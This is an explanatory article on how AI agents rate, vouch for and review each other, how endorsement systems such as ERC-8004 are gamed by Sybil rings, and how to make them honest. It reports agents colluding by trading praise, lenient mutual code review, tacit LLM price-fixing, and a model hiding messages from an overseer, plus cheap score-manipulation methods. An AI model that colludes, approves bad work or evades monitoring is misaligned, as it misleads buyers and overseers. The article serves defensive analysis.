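# Endorsement among AI agents: how ratings and vouching work, how they become collusive, and how to keep them honest

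## What it means for one AI agent to endorse another, and how that goes wrong

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model plans a step towards a goal, acts using its tools, observes the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a model that answers one prompt and stops. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and gains from its success.

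Agents increasingly deal with other agents. In an agent marketplace, they buy and sell services for their operators, often for fractions of a cent. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) reports on one such market, from the exchange OKX, where agents settle their own micropayments and build lasting reputations with no human involved. In Anthropic's experiment *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, and agents running on the company's Claude model pitched and haggled on their behalf.

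Agents also interact in pipelines, where one agent's output becomes another's input. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a principal agent splits a task, gives the parts to sub-agents, reviews their outputs and combines them into one result, for instance by a vote.

In both settings an agent has to use work it did not do and often cannot check, so it relies on what other agents have said. An endorsement is any statement by one agent that others may use as a reason to trust another agent or its work. The word covers several different acts.

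### Ratings, recommendations, vouches and verdicts

The most familiar form of endorsement is a rating after a purchase. Vouchnet, a small online review service, instructs agents to file a star rating whenever they finish working with another agent, with separate scores for whatever they observed. It tells them the stars should reflect the actual interaction, "not always 5", which suggests that it expected many fives.

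A recommendation influences which agent gets future work. In *AgentNet* (2026), a hackathon project with 48 registered agents, an image-making bot that gets a question about horoscopes can search the network, find an astrology bot and send the user there. An agent that hires a subcontractor on another agent's recommendation has more at stake, because its own result depends on the subcontractor. Platforms can also make recommendations. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a search that ranks agents by capability, reputation, price and availability, so past ratings help decide who gets new work.

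A vouch endorses an agent itself, and the voucher sometimes stakes its own money or reputation on it. In *PANDA*, Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026) built a system in which agents with different owners form teams. A newcomer can join only after an existing member checks its identity through an outside channel and signs a certificate for it. Other agents then extend trust along chains of certificates that start from themselves or from a founding member, and each agent chooses the maximum chain length it will accept. In reputation systems, a founder that others trust in advance is called a *seed*.

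The last case is the acceptance verdict, in which one agent in a pipeline decides that another agent's work passes. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used dozens of Claude agents to translate Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. One agent wrote each piece of code, two more reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but none of the writer's reasoning, and were told to find what was wrong with it. One bug they caught, in code that had compiled and looked plausible, would have made the program free the same piece of memory twice.

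Such reviews are already common on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written code submissions to popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and 59% of the rest were reviewed only by agents, so 84% of all submissions had no recorded human review. A review need not end in approval, so these figures don't measure how often agents endorsed the code.

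### Reputation among strangers

How much an agent needs endorsements from others depends on who governs the agents around it. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation runs alone, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that runs all the agents itself can read their logs and switch off the bad ones, but nobody can do this across the open internet. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for listing and rating agents on a blockchain, is meant for such open settings, where parties have no prior reason to trust each other. People in the same position rely on brands, reviews and the courts, but as *Anduin* (2026) points out, autonomous agents cannot use these efficiently, and a payment of half a cent is too small to sue over.

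A reputation system fills the gap by recording past dealings, aggregating the records into something short enough to use, and informing the next choice. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a design, not yet built, that gives each of these functions its own component. Every check of an agent's work produces a record of the agent, the task, the method of checking and the outcome, along with a grade for how hard that method is to fool. The records go onto separate cards, one per type of work, and a policy engine reads the relevant card when it assigns a task.

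Their example shows why the middle step matters. Agent A has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, judged by automated tests. Agent B has done only 50, at 88%, but has completed 30 security audits at 85%, judged by expert reviewers. Somebody needs an audit of a program that controls $10 million. A ranks higher on a single overall score, but B ranks higher on the security cards, even if A has done ten security jobs, because only automated scanners checked those ten.

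Reputation also changes how agents behave, or at least how their operators set them up. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes how an agent with a good reputation can keep earning from it or exploit it by cheating once. Future income deters cheating only if the bad record stays with the agent. An operator who can abandon a disgraced identity and return under a new one, which economists call whitewashing, has much less to lose.

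Endorsing an agent is different from verifying its identity, which establishes who the agent is but not how well it works. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes tying each agent to a decentralised identifier, a name that the agent can prove cryptographically is its own. This gives ratings something to attach to. But according to *The Agent Economy* (2026), an agent can generate such an identifier the moment it starts up, and only its record in later dealings gives anyone a reason to trust it. The certificates in PANDA mostly verify identity. The certifying member has confirmed that a key belongs to a name, and has passed on a list of capabilities that the newcomer advertises but nobody has necessarily tested.

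A valid credential can also come to carry praise that someone else earned. *ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025), a draft standard for vouching between agents, ties endorsements to a name on the Ethereum blockchain, so whoever acquires the name inherits every endorsement that earlier partners gave it.

### How endorsements stop informing

An operator with a mediocre translation agent can register twenty more identities and have each one buy a one-cent translation and give it five stars. These are Sybil identities, meaning identities that one party secretly controls, and together they form a *ring*, a group that endorses its members regardless of merit. Human sellers have long done this with fake accounts. *Tempting the Agent* notes that agents make it easier because software can create and coordinate the identities by itself. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found this style of manipulation widespread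 on all three blockchains it examined.

Agents with different owners can also form a ring. Suppose one company runs a coding agent and another runs a testing agent, and each agent sends the other customers and five-star ratings regardless of the quality of the work. The identities and purchases are all genuine. Existing designs give agents a motive to do this. AgentNet's makers advertise that after a referral "Both agents grow", and on Vouchnet an agent's reviews count for more as its past partners vouch for it, so a harsh review may reduce the weight of the reviewer's future reviews. These designs show that honesty can conflict with self-interest, though they aren't evidence that any agent has traded praise on either system.

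Trading praise is a plain case of collusion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes collusion in general as secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense, usually in breach of a law, rule or ethical standard. Economists call it explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when they do not. For AI systems, the paper widens the term to any unwanted cooperation, for three reasons that also apply to endorsement. Simple systems may have nothing that could be called intent, existing law may not forbid what they do, and the line between explicit and tacit collusion blurs when agents can communicate in ways people do not recognise. In one experiment the paper cites, GPT-4, now an old model, got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. Colluding agents need not be competitors. If two agents in the same pipeline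 both gain from finishing quickly, a lenient review benefits both and harms whoever uses the result.

In this last situation, reviews can become unreliable without any agreement between the agents. Two coding agents might review each other's work every day and adapt to the results. Because a rejection means another round of revision and perhaps a stricter review in return, while a pass lets both move on, each could become a little more forgiving over a few hundred rounds without either proposing it. Researchers have begun to test how readily agents accept each other's bad work.

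The best-known evidence for this kind of drift comes from petrol stations. Hammond and colleagues report that after German stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across markets with some competition. The most likely explanation is that the algorithms adapted to each other and stopped competing. This is inferred from prices, and setting prices is different from judging code. The case is still relevant to endorsement because it suggests that adaptive programs can reach a mutually beneficial arrangement that nobody told them to seek. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) works through a version with language-model agents, in which sellers' agents watch each other's prices, settle well above the competitive level, and leave no messages for an investigator to find.

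Agents that share a model can fail together without colluding. Suppose a writer and its two reviewers all run on a model that has never learned that a certain library function is unsafe. The writer uses the function and both reviewers pass it in good faith. None of them gains from this or breaks a rule. Hammond and colleagues expect such correlated failures because only a few firms can afford to build the leading models, and those models learn from heavily overlapping data.

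AI products often review their own code on GitHub, but the GitHub data don't make clear how much harm this does. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 agent-written submissions that received at least one AI review, and in 208,145 of them the same product was both author and reviewer. Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the AI-reviewed submissions that it had written. For three of the four reviewing products compared, reviews of the product's own code contained about 60% more comments on average than reviews of others' code, which suggests that the products weren't simply approving their own work. But more comments don't necessarily mean a stricter review, the submissions differed in many other ways, and two products may run on the same model. The study's data also lack a list of the real defects, so they can't show which ones author and reviewer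 both missed.

Hiding the writer's reasoning from Bun's reviewers kept them from being talked into an error, and they caught real bugs. But it could not give them knowledge that the model lacked. Sumner had the project's existing test suite for that, which does not depend on any model's opinion. When the full suite first ran on the project's servers, 972 test files failed, all on code that had already been reviewed.

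### What five endorsements are worth

A small calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose a buyer starts at even odds that an agent is reliable. A reliable agent gets any given endorsement with probability 0.8, and an unreliable one with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on evidence, an endorsement multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 0.8/0.2 = 4. One endorsement takes the buyer's odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%.

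Five endorsers who each look for themselves multiply the odds by four, five times over:

4⁵ = 1,024, so the odds are 1,024:1 and the probability is 99.9%.

If one endorser forms an honest opinion and the other four copy it, or if all five share a model and always reach the same verdict, the buyer still sees five endorsements, but they reflect only one opinion. The odds therefore stay at 4:1 and the probability at 80%.

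If all five endorsements come from a controller that endorses everything, they are certain to appear whether or not the agent is reliable. The ratio is 1, so the buyer's estimate that the agent is reliable stays at 50%, as it would with five thousand such endorsements. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports 1,181 feedback records from one reviewer about one agent, which amount to at most one opinion.

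Buyers rarely know which of these cases they are in, and even a mild suspicion weakens the evidence considerably. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a single controller wrote all five endorsements, and otherwise they are independent. A reliable agent then shows five endorsements with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.395, and an unreliable agent with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵, or about 0.100. The buyer's confidence that the agent is reliable is then 79.7%, slightly lower than after one endorsement from a source beyond suspicion. If the chance of a single controller is one in a hundred, confidence rises to 97%. Checking where endorsements come from can therefore help a buyer more than collecting additional ones.

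That calculation also assumes that reliable and unreliable agents are equally likely to be backed by a ring. If a third of unreliable agents bought a ring's backing and no reliable agent did, an agent with five endorsements out of five would have a 49.6% chance of being reliable, slightly lower than before the buyer read the endorsements.

Leniency makes each endorsement weaker evidence, even when reviewers are independent. Suppose the reviewers have become more lenient and now pass reliable agents with probability 0.9 and unreliable ones with probability 0.6. Each endorsement then multiplies the odds that an agent is reliable by only 1.5. Starting from even odds, one endorsement raises the probability that the agent is reliable to 60%, and five raise it to 88%.

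### Why one remedy will not do

An auditor can counter Sybil identities by making identities harder to obtain, or by using a *sybilproof* score, one that no party can raise for itself by adding fake identities. Neither does much to stop traded praise. The two companies in the example would pass any identity check because they are separate companies. Only the pattern of who endorses whom might give them away. Auditors study this pattern as an *endorsement graph*, a network whose nodes are agents and whose arrows are endorsements, weighted by strength. It also helps to keep agents from choosing their partners. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning verifiers at random and having a second one check important work independently.

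Searching the agents' messages for a deal may expose explicit collusion, but if reviewers have simply grown lenient, there is no deal to find. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, also warns that agents that coordinate in ordinary language are harder to catch than older algorithms, which needed a special protocol. For its price-fixing case, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes monitoring the agents' written reasoning and, as a backup, the behaviour of the whole population. A pipeline's owner can also address the cause by changing what a reviewer gains from passing bad work.

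Penalties are useless when agents share a blind spot, because the agents were already reviewing honestly. They need a reviewer built on a different model, or a check that involves no model, such as a test suite. Hammond and colleagues observe that decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, so the records of five honest reviewers on one model may look much like those of a collusion ring. An auditor who punishes agreement itself will punish these reviewers too. The opposite mistake is to require only a variety of models, which does little to stop an operator who can run twenty fake customers on twenty different ones.

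An honest system has to produce endorsements that are informative, independent, and costly to fake. Endorsements are informative when bad agents get them much less often than good ones, so an endorser that never refuses adds no information. To ensure independence, the system should count separate sources of judgement rather than separate statements. The cost of faking an endorsement should be in proportion to what a false one can earn, but any burden on fraudsters also falls on honest newcomers with no record. Chishti and colleagues list this "cold start" among the problems they leave open, and mention higher deposits or a trial period on low-risk tasks as possible solutions.

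Endorsements must also be reversible. A verdict given in good faith can turn out to be wrong, and an agent that deserved its praise may later run on a different model. In the design by Chishti and colleagues, each record has a field for later disputes and reversals, which can lower the agent's score and lead to stricter checks on its next jobs. Bryan distinguishes two ways an endorser can respond when it changes its mind. It can withdraw its endorsement, though it may still end up relying on the agent because others it trusts continue to vouch for it. Or it can issue a denial and refuse to rely on the agent, no matter who else vouches for it.

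## Deciding who may endorse: the cost of identities and proof of dealings

An endorsement system must decide whose endorsements count before it can add them up. This is hard on the open internet because anyone can create new identities for free.

John Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a network of strangers can do little by itself to stop one party from posing as many. A computer on such a network sees only messages, so it can't tell how many people are sending them. It can set a task for each name that uses up something limited, such as computing time, and accept only the names whose tasks are completed. But the task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so a party with fifty times that member's computing power can pass for fifty members. If the tests don't all run at the same moment, one machine can complete them one after another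 and pass for any number of members.

Vouching doesn't protect the network either. If it admits anyone for whom three existing members vouch, a party that gets three identities admitted can use them to admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that only a central authority can rule out the attack, unless all participants have roughly equal resources and prove it at the same time, which is unrealistic. The authority can be a modest one. Douceur's examples include the bodies that allocate internet addresses, on which some supposedly decentralised systems already relied.

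Free names also make whitewashing easy, because anyone with a bad record can return under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) models a community in which strangers meet in random pairs, see each other's history under the current name, and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. A bad record puts someone at a disadvantage only if having no record does too, so the community has to treat newcomers badly until they have built a good record. The paper proves that no other stable arrangement in its model yields much more cooperation.

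Suppose an established translation agent earns $1 a job, but could make $5 on one job by taking the money and delivering rubbish. If new names are free, it can cheat, change its name and cheat again. If buyers pay newcomers nothing for their first ten jobs, cheating earns an extra $4 but costs the agent $10 in unpaid work under its next name, so it is no longer worthwhile. But honest newcomers must also work ten jobs for nothing, and some will decide not to start.

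Friedman and Resnick considered charging for entry, but a fee high enough to stop cheats may also keep out honest people with little money. They preferred having an intermediary give each person a single free name that can't be replaced. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary do this without learning which name belongs to whom.

On agent registries, an operator may not even need a new name to leave a bad record behind, because moving to another blockchain is enough. Singh (2026) points out in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, that an agent registered on one blockchain starts from zero on the next.

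### Making identities scarce

A deposit is the most direct way to put a price on an identity, but a refundable one costs a fraudster less than the amount deposited. Twenty fake identities at $10 each tie up $200. If the fraudster gets all of it back after a month, the cost is a month's interest, about 83 cents at 5% a year. The deterrent is the chance of losing the deposit. If that chance is one in ten, the expected loss is $20.

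A contributor to Ethereum's discussion thread on ERC-8004 proposed a deposit that grows with the value of the jobs an agent takes. If a majority of independent validators upheld a client's complaint, the system would destroy part of the deposit and compensate the client with the rest. This moves Douceur's problem to the validators, since somebody has to establish that they are separate parties. The proposal would also let agents convert a good record into tradeable tokens that reduce later deposits, so a newcomer could lower its deposit by buying tokens that another agent had earned.

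Somebody also has to choose the amount. Ten dollars is negligible to a firm selling $10,000 audits, but it is the revenue from 2,000 jobs for an agent that sells lookups at half a cent each. Chishti and colleagues would require a larger amount from an agent with little track record in the relevant type of work, which protects the buyer but charges newcomers the most.

Verifying operators means checking company registrations, identity papers or bank accounts. It shows that a legal person is responsible for the agent, which gives a cheated buyer somebody to pursue. It also costs money, reduces privacy, and shuts out hobbyists, people without the right papers and anyone with a good reason to stay anonymous. One person can own several companies, so the number of verified operators can be higher than the number of people behind them.

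Other kinds of verification can look similar without showing who is behind an agent. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), a finished Ethereum standard, defines checks of an agent's code, website, wallet, media and associated tokens. An operator with twenty clean websites and twenty clean wallets could pass them twenty times.

Proof of personhood tries to limit how many identities each person can hold. An issuer confirms that an applicant is a living human who hasn't applied before, for instance by scanning an iris as the company World does, and then issues one credential, which need not reveal a name. But this excludes people who can't reach a scanner or don't want to use one, and it can't stop a person from renting the credential out. The rental price then becomes the price of a fake reviewer. One credential per person also fits agents poorly, since one person may legitimately run a hundred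 of them. A registry could allow this and still count all hundred as one reviewer.

The remaining option is curation, where someone keeps a list of endorsers they trust. It needs no deposits or documents, and a ring of strangers can't influence it. But the curator must already know good endorsers and keep the list up to date, and gains power over who gets work. Seed-based scores extend such a list by spreading trust outwards from it.

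Most of these schemes reduce privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, observes that filtering out fake reviewers requires identifying the real ones. On ERC-8004, anyone can already list all the feedback a client has given about an agent and infer, for example, the client's trading patterns. Anonymous credentials, much like Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable names, would let a reviewer prove that it qualifies without revealing which reviewer it is.

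### When a record changes hands

Each of these checks applies to whoever controls the identity at the time. An ERC-8004 identity is a token of the same type as a digital collectible, and its owner can sell it. The registry records feedback under the token's number, so the feedback passes to the buyer, as endorsements do under ERC-8107.

Say an operator runs a careful agent for a year, collects 300 ratings averaging 96, and sells the token to someone who connects it to a cheaper and worse model. The 300 ratings may all be accurate, but they describe the seller's agent. A cheat may well outbid an honest buyer, because a cheat can use up a good reputation in a week of large frauds, while an honest owner earns from it slowly. The sale also undermines the dues that Friedman and Resnick described, because an operator with a ruined name doesn't have to work ten jobs for nothing if a clean name is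 for sale for less.

After a sale, the registry clears the payment address so that customers don't go on paying the old owner, but it leaves the feedback unchanged.

Wiping the record at every transfer would also penalise owners who only move the token to a safer wallet, because that looks the same as a sale. Banning transfers wouldn't stop sales either, because the seller can hand over the private key and leave no trace on the blockchain. A registry could show feedback from before and after the last transfer separately, which would at least expose sales made by transferring the token. But tradeable names also give an operator who plans to leave the market a reason to do good work to the end, because a clean record can be sold.

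Stealing a reviewer's wallet key has a similar effect. Quicknode, which runs an explorer for the registries, warns that the thief can file feedback from the wallet's address, praising or condemning anyone.

### An open registry put to the test

ERC-8004 has almost none of these barriers, so its first months show what happens without them. The standard defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent its numbered token, which points to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The Reputation Registry stores each piece of feedback as a number, with up to two labels for what it measures and an optional link to a longer file. The Validation Registry is for independent checkers, who might re-run a piece of work or verify a cryptographic proof of how an agent did it.

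Anyone with a blockchain address can file feedback on an agent without registering or having dealt with it. The contract, the program that runs the registry, rejects feedback only from the agent's owner and authorised operators, who can get around this by using another wallet.

Xihan Xiong and colleagues measured the outcome in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. They collected every identity and feedback event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch on each chain (29 January 2026 on Ethereum, a few days later on the others) to 13 May 2026. They also collected the files that the records link to, the transaction fees, and payments made with x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services. Nobody had deployed the Validation Registry on these chains, so the study covers the other two registries.

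One analysis found 173,473 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that declared at least one service. A separate analysis of Ethereum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that about 95% of agents had no clients. Of the 1,652 agents that had any, 1,473 had exactly one.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
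|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged feedback is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Feedback with no payment or task evidence | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

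Xiong and colleagues found that an agent's average score fails all four conditions that any trustworthy score would need to meet: the numbers in the average must be comparable, a few hostile inputs must not be able to move the score at will, each record must reflect a real interaction, and manipulating the score must cost more than it can earn.

Scores in the registry aren't comparable because reviewers can enter any number under any label. They have used the same field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no checks, response times and revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, values under the label "review" range from 3 to 100 with a median of 4, so some reviewers were evidently scoring out of 5 and others out of 100. If two clients both give the top score, one 5 out of 5 and the other 100 out of 100, the average is 52.5.

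The same agent's scores on different chains are also nearly unrelated. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation was 0.05, no better than chance. If the scores measured how good an agent is, they should agree more.

### What it costs to move a score

Since the registry doesn't limit feedback to a sensible range, one record can change an agent's average to any value. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 records averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

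Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this but leave scores easy to inflate. Suppose an agent has n ratings with mean m, and its operator wants the mean to reach a threshold t. Adding k ratings of 100 gives a new mean of (nm + 100k)/(n + k). Setting this to at least t and solving for k gives

k = n(t − m)/(100 − t), rounded up to a whole number.

An agent with two ratings averaging 85 needs one rating of 100 to raise its average to 90 (2 × 5/10 = 1). An agent with twenty ratings averaging 80 needs twenty (20 × 10/10 = 20). The cost of manipulation therefore rises in proportion to the number of honest ratings, but at Base's median fee, twenty ratings cost about five cents. If ratings were not capped at 100, a single rating of 290 would raise the second agent's average to 90.

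Most agents have few ratings, so an operator can usually raise an agent's mean rating easily. Looking only at labels that seem to use a 0–100 scale, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each chain needed just one top rating to reach a mean of 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer.

The researchers compared this small expense with the payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents with at least one traceable payment, the median total was $0.70, 259 times the cost of one feedback record. These payments are not the extra profit from a fake rating, which nobody has measured. But a fake rating on Base pays for itself if it brings in more than about a quarter of a cent.

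At these prices, requiring more feedback doesn't help much either. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed scoring layer for ERC-8004, gives half weight to an agent with one feedback record and full weight to an agent with 1,024 or more. This is a form of paying dues, but 1,024 records cost only about $2.76 on Base. TAP also adds a bonus for feedback on several chains, but one record on each of the three chains studied costs a little over six cents in total.

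### Does a shared funder mean a shared owner?

The low cost shows that manipulation is easy. To find out how much had happened, Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet. A new wallet can't pay transaction fees until somebody sends it the blockchain's own currency, so almost every reviewer has a first funder. The researchers grouped reviewers who shared a first funder, followed sequences in which one reviewer had funded the next, and merged groups that overlapped across blockchains. They excluded funders that were smart contracts, treating these as shared infrastructure. They flagged the reviewers in the resulting groups.

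Some of these groups are very hard to explain innocently, and whatever their purpose, their members should not be counted as separate opinions. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder filed 21,863 records about 312 agents, roughly three-quarters of all the feedback on that chain. Almost three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70, and they filed 6,295 records on their busiest day. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder filed 90 records about just three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100.

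But common funding doesn't always mean common control. A platform may create a wallet for each new user and put a few cents in it for fees, which makes the platform the first funder of people who have never met. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* describes catalogues that would let logged-in users rate agents and would then publish the ratings on the blockchain. The study found platforms handing out identities in bulk. An account associated with one of them, Nookplot, had registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

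Exchanges are another source of error. Many people get their first coins by withdrawing them from a large exchange, which typically pays from an ordinary wallet rather than a smart contract. The study's rule excludes smart contracts but has no stated exception for exchange wallets. Two strangers who got their first coins from the same exchange wallet would share a first funder.

The rule behind the 90.6% can also miss rings. In the clearest case on Base, 80 wallets each gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one then became inactive. The rule missed them because their operator had funded them through a contract. The researchers found them by analysing funding transactions separately.

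If the flagged feedback came from rings promoting their members, it should have raised those members' scores, and on Ethereum it did. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged records raised the displayed score by a median of 11.0 points, and by 15.9 points for agents with a working description and a declared service. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged feedback lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base it made almost no difference. Of the rated agents on Base that had no description file, 98.5% had received flagged feedback, and there is little reason to pay for praise of an agent that customers can't find. The labels used on Base include "trustscore" and "contractrisk", which would fit automated services that score everything in the registry. The score comparisons cover only the minority of agents with both kinds of feedback, but these findings suggest that much of what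 the researchers flagged outside Ethereum was automated but not promotional.

The flagged percentages are therefore good evidence that there were far fewer independent opinions than reviewers, but weaker evidence of how many reviewers cheated. The study has no sample of reviewers known to be independent, so the rule's error rate is unknown. An auditor can reasonably use shared funding to limit a group's combined weight, but needs more evidence before accusing its members of cheating. Other patterns in the endorsement graph can provide some of that evidence.

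### Asking for a receipt

A registry can request proof that a reviewer dealt with the agent instead of proof of the reviewer's identity. Online shops do this when they mark a review as a verified purchase. On ERC-8004, a reviewer may attach a payment reference or a task number, but hardly anyone does, and the registry doesn't require or check either.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for dealings that reviewers had not mentioned. Only 6.2% of Base reviewers had ever authorised a transfer of the dollar-backed currency USDC in the form that x402 uses. Nobody can confirm from these payment records that the other 93.8% had used the agents they rated, though they might have paid from another wallet or in another currency, or used a free service.

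On Base, only 770 feedback records claimed proof of payment, and the shared-funding rule flagged 713 of them, or 92.6%, the same rate as for feedback with no evidence. The researchers concluded that the claims are worthless, since anyone can type anything into the field. But in their appendix, 669 of the records carry a payment number that matches a real transaction, and 668 of those payments went into the escrow account of a marketplace called the Agent Commerce Protocol. The rule left only 57 of the 770 records unflagged, so at least 611 flagged records point to a real payment into escrow. Either operators were buying from themselves to create receipts, or the rule flagged genuine customers. We can't tell which from the data, because the payments into escrow don't identify the agent that earned them.

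This also complicates the researchers' remedy, which is to have the protocol confirm that the rated agent's registered wallet received the payment before the feedback arrived. In their data, no escrow payment went to any agent's registered wallet. Applied literally, the check would reject nearly every genuine payment reference in the dataset. A workable version would need the escrow service to certify which agent did which job.

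Even a perfect check would prove only that money moved. An operator who buys a one-cent translation from its own agent gets the cent back, less the marketplace's fee. With a 10% fee, the receipt costs a tenth of a cent, on top of about a quarter of a cent to file the feedback. Faking a review costs more if its weight depends on the amount paid. At the same fee, an operator would spend $10 to gain the influence of $100 in purchases. But then big spenders look trustworthy, as CryptoSlate notes. A firm that bought $10,000 of data would count for more than a thousand people who each bought a $5 translation. Ratings built from the whole network of payments are designed to limit self-dealing in other ways.

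Some services remove the reviewer altogether. The developer of Assay Protocol describes, in Ethereum's discussion thread, an escrow contract that automatically files feedback after every successful settlement, using a score calculated from past settlements. Nobody can file such a record without a transaction. But if the contract files feedback only after successes, the registry doesn't record failed jobs. An agent can also still earn feedback by buying from itself, because that purchase settles like any other.

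Ethereum's first draft of ERC-8004, from August 2025, used a different proof of dealings. An agent that accepted a task authorised the client to rate it afterwards. A fraudulent agent could authorise its own fake clients and refuse to authorise real ones. A later draft kept the requirement but noted that it only partly reduced spam and left Sybil attacks possible. In the discussion thread, a contributor argued for dropping the requirement because it discouraged feedback without improving the quality of the feedback. Shortly before launch, the newsletter Bankless still described the signed authorisation as compulsory, but the contracts that went live don't require one.

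The critic was right that authorisation couldn't stop an agent from praising itself, but it did make it harder for strangers to attack an agent, because they needed that agent's signature first. The later draft also limited scores to between 0 and 100, but the launched version dropped both rules. Either rule would have blocked the rating of −155,000 that could sink the most popular agent.

### Who should do the filtering

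ERC-8004's designers intended the registry to make feedback public in one format and competing services to decide whom to believe. They never meant anyone to rely on the raw average. The registry's summary function requires the caller to list the reviewers to include, and the specification warns that unfiltered results are open to Sybil attacks. According to Singh, the main reason for this design is that contributors to the early discussion feared a single official score would lead to monopoly and gaming. Buyers may also want to weigh the same feedback differently, depending on whether they are ordering a pizza or hiring an auditor.

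This is a fair reply to part of the study. Xiong and colleagues showed that one record can move the unfiltered average, which the designers had told people not to use. But they also found that the reviewer-rating services the plan depends on had yet to emerge. The company Helixa ignores the raw average and computes its own score for agents on Base, but this helps only people who use Helixa. RNWY, which sells a competing trust service, reports that Davide Crapis, a co-author of the standard, has talked of independent "watchtowers" that would monitor agents, but the specification doesn't mention them.

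Filtering also can't recover facts that nobody recorded. Singh advises buyers to count only feedback that comes from known clients or includes proof of payment. Across all three chains, only 772 of about 155,000 records included a claimed proof of payment, and none of those were on BNB Smart Chain. Services built on the registry can choose how to weigh these proofs, but the registry has to collect them when the feedback arrives.

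Xiong and colleagues propose building more protection into the registry itself, though they haven't built or tested any of it. A standard test would check whether an agent is live, so that searches can hide placeholders. Each label would have a fixed unit and range, and the contract would reject values outside that range. Feedback would have to point to a verifiable payment or task, or the registry would at least count feedback with and without that proof separately. The default summary would use a median or an average that ignores extremes, and limit how much any one reviewer can contribute. Reviewers would have to spend more to gain influence as the stakes rise, through deposits they can lose or weights tied to payments. The registry would also group reviewers by funding source or verified identity, cap each group's influence, and bar an owner's whole funding group from rating the owner's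 agent.

The median and the limit per reviewer become useful only once identities are scarce, so the cap on funding groups matters most. To control the median, an attacker needs more ratings than the honest reviewers have given. Rated agents on Base have about four records each, so five fake ones would be enough, at a cost of less than a cent and a half. A limit per reviewer only forces the attacker to create five wallets. The cap on funding groups is hard to apply to exchanges, though. If the registry treats all of a large exchange's customers as one group, thousands of honest people share a single cap. If it exempts the exchange, an operator can withdraw coins separately to each fake wallet, and they will look like ordinary customers' wallets.

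Singh's account of the standard, dated 9 September 2026, includes none of the recommendations. ERC-8004 was still a draft, any address except the owner's and operators' could still rate an agent, and receipts were still optional. The identity and reputation registries had spread to more than twenty networks, but the Validation Registry, which might have offered stronger evidence than ratings do, had gone back for redesign. Registrations have multiplied, and ASPERN's live counter, *Independent evidence and risk intelligence for autonomous capital*, shows 941,317, of which 22% have a readable description.

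林 (2026), in *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證*, reports that a group of developers submitted a companion proposal, ERC-8294, in June. It would let whoever requests a check of an agent's work specify both how many validators must take part and how many independent operators they must come from. Independent operators are the right thing to count, but the draft defines only the format of the request and leaves each network to decide how to choose validators. Every network that adopts it will still have to find out which operators are independent, using the same deposits, documents and lists as everyone else.

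## Getting honest reports from agents that are rated in return

A reviewer with a real identity and a real purchase may still have reasons to lie. Suppose a research agent buys a translation, finds it full of errors, and knows that the translator will rate it as a customer. An honest two-star rating would help later buyers but wouldn't benefit the research agent, and the translator might give it two stars in return. A five-star rating has no downside for the research agent and may get it five stars back. The translator faces the same choice, so the two can end up praising each other without discussing it.

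### Retaliation on eBay

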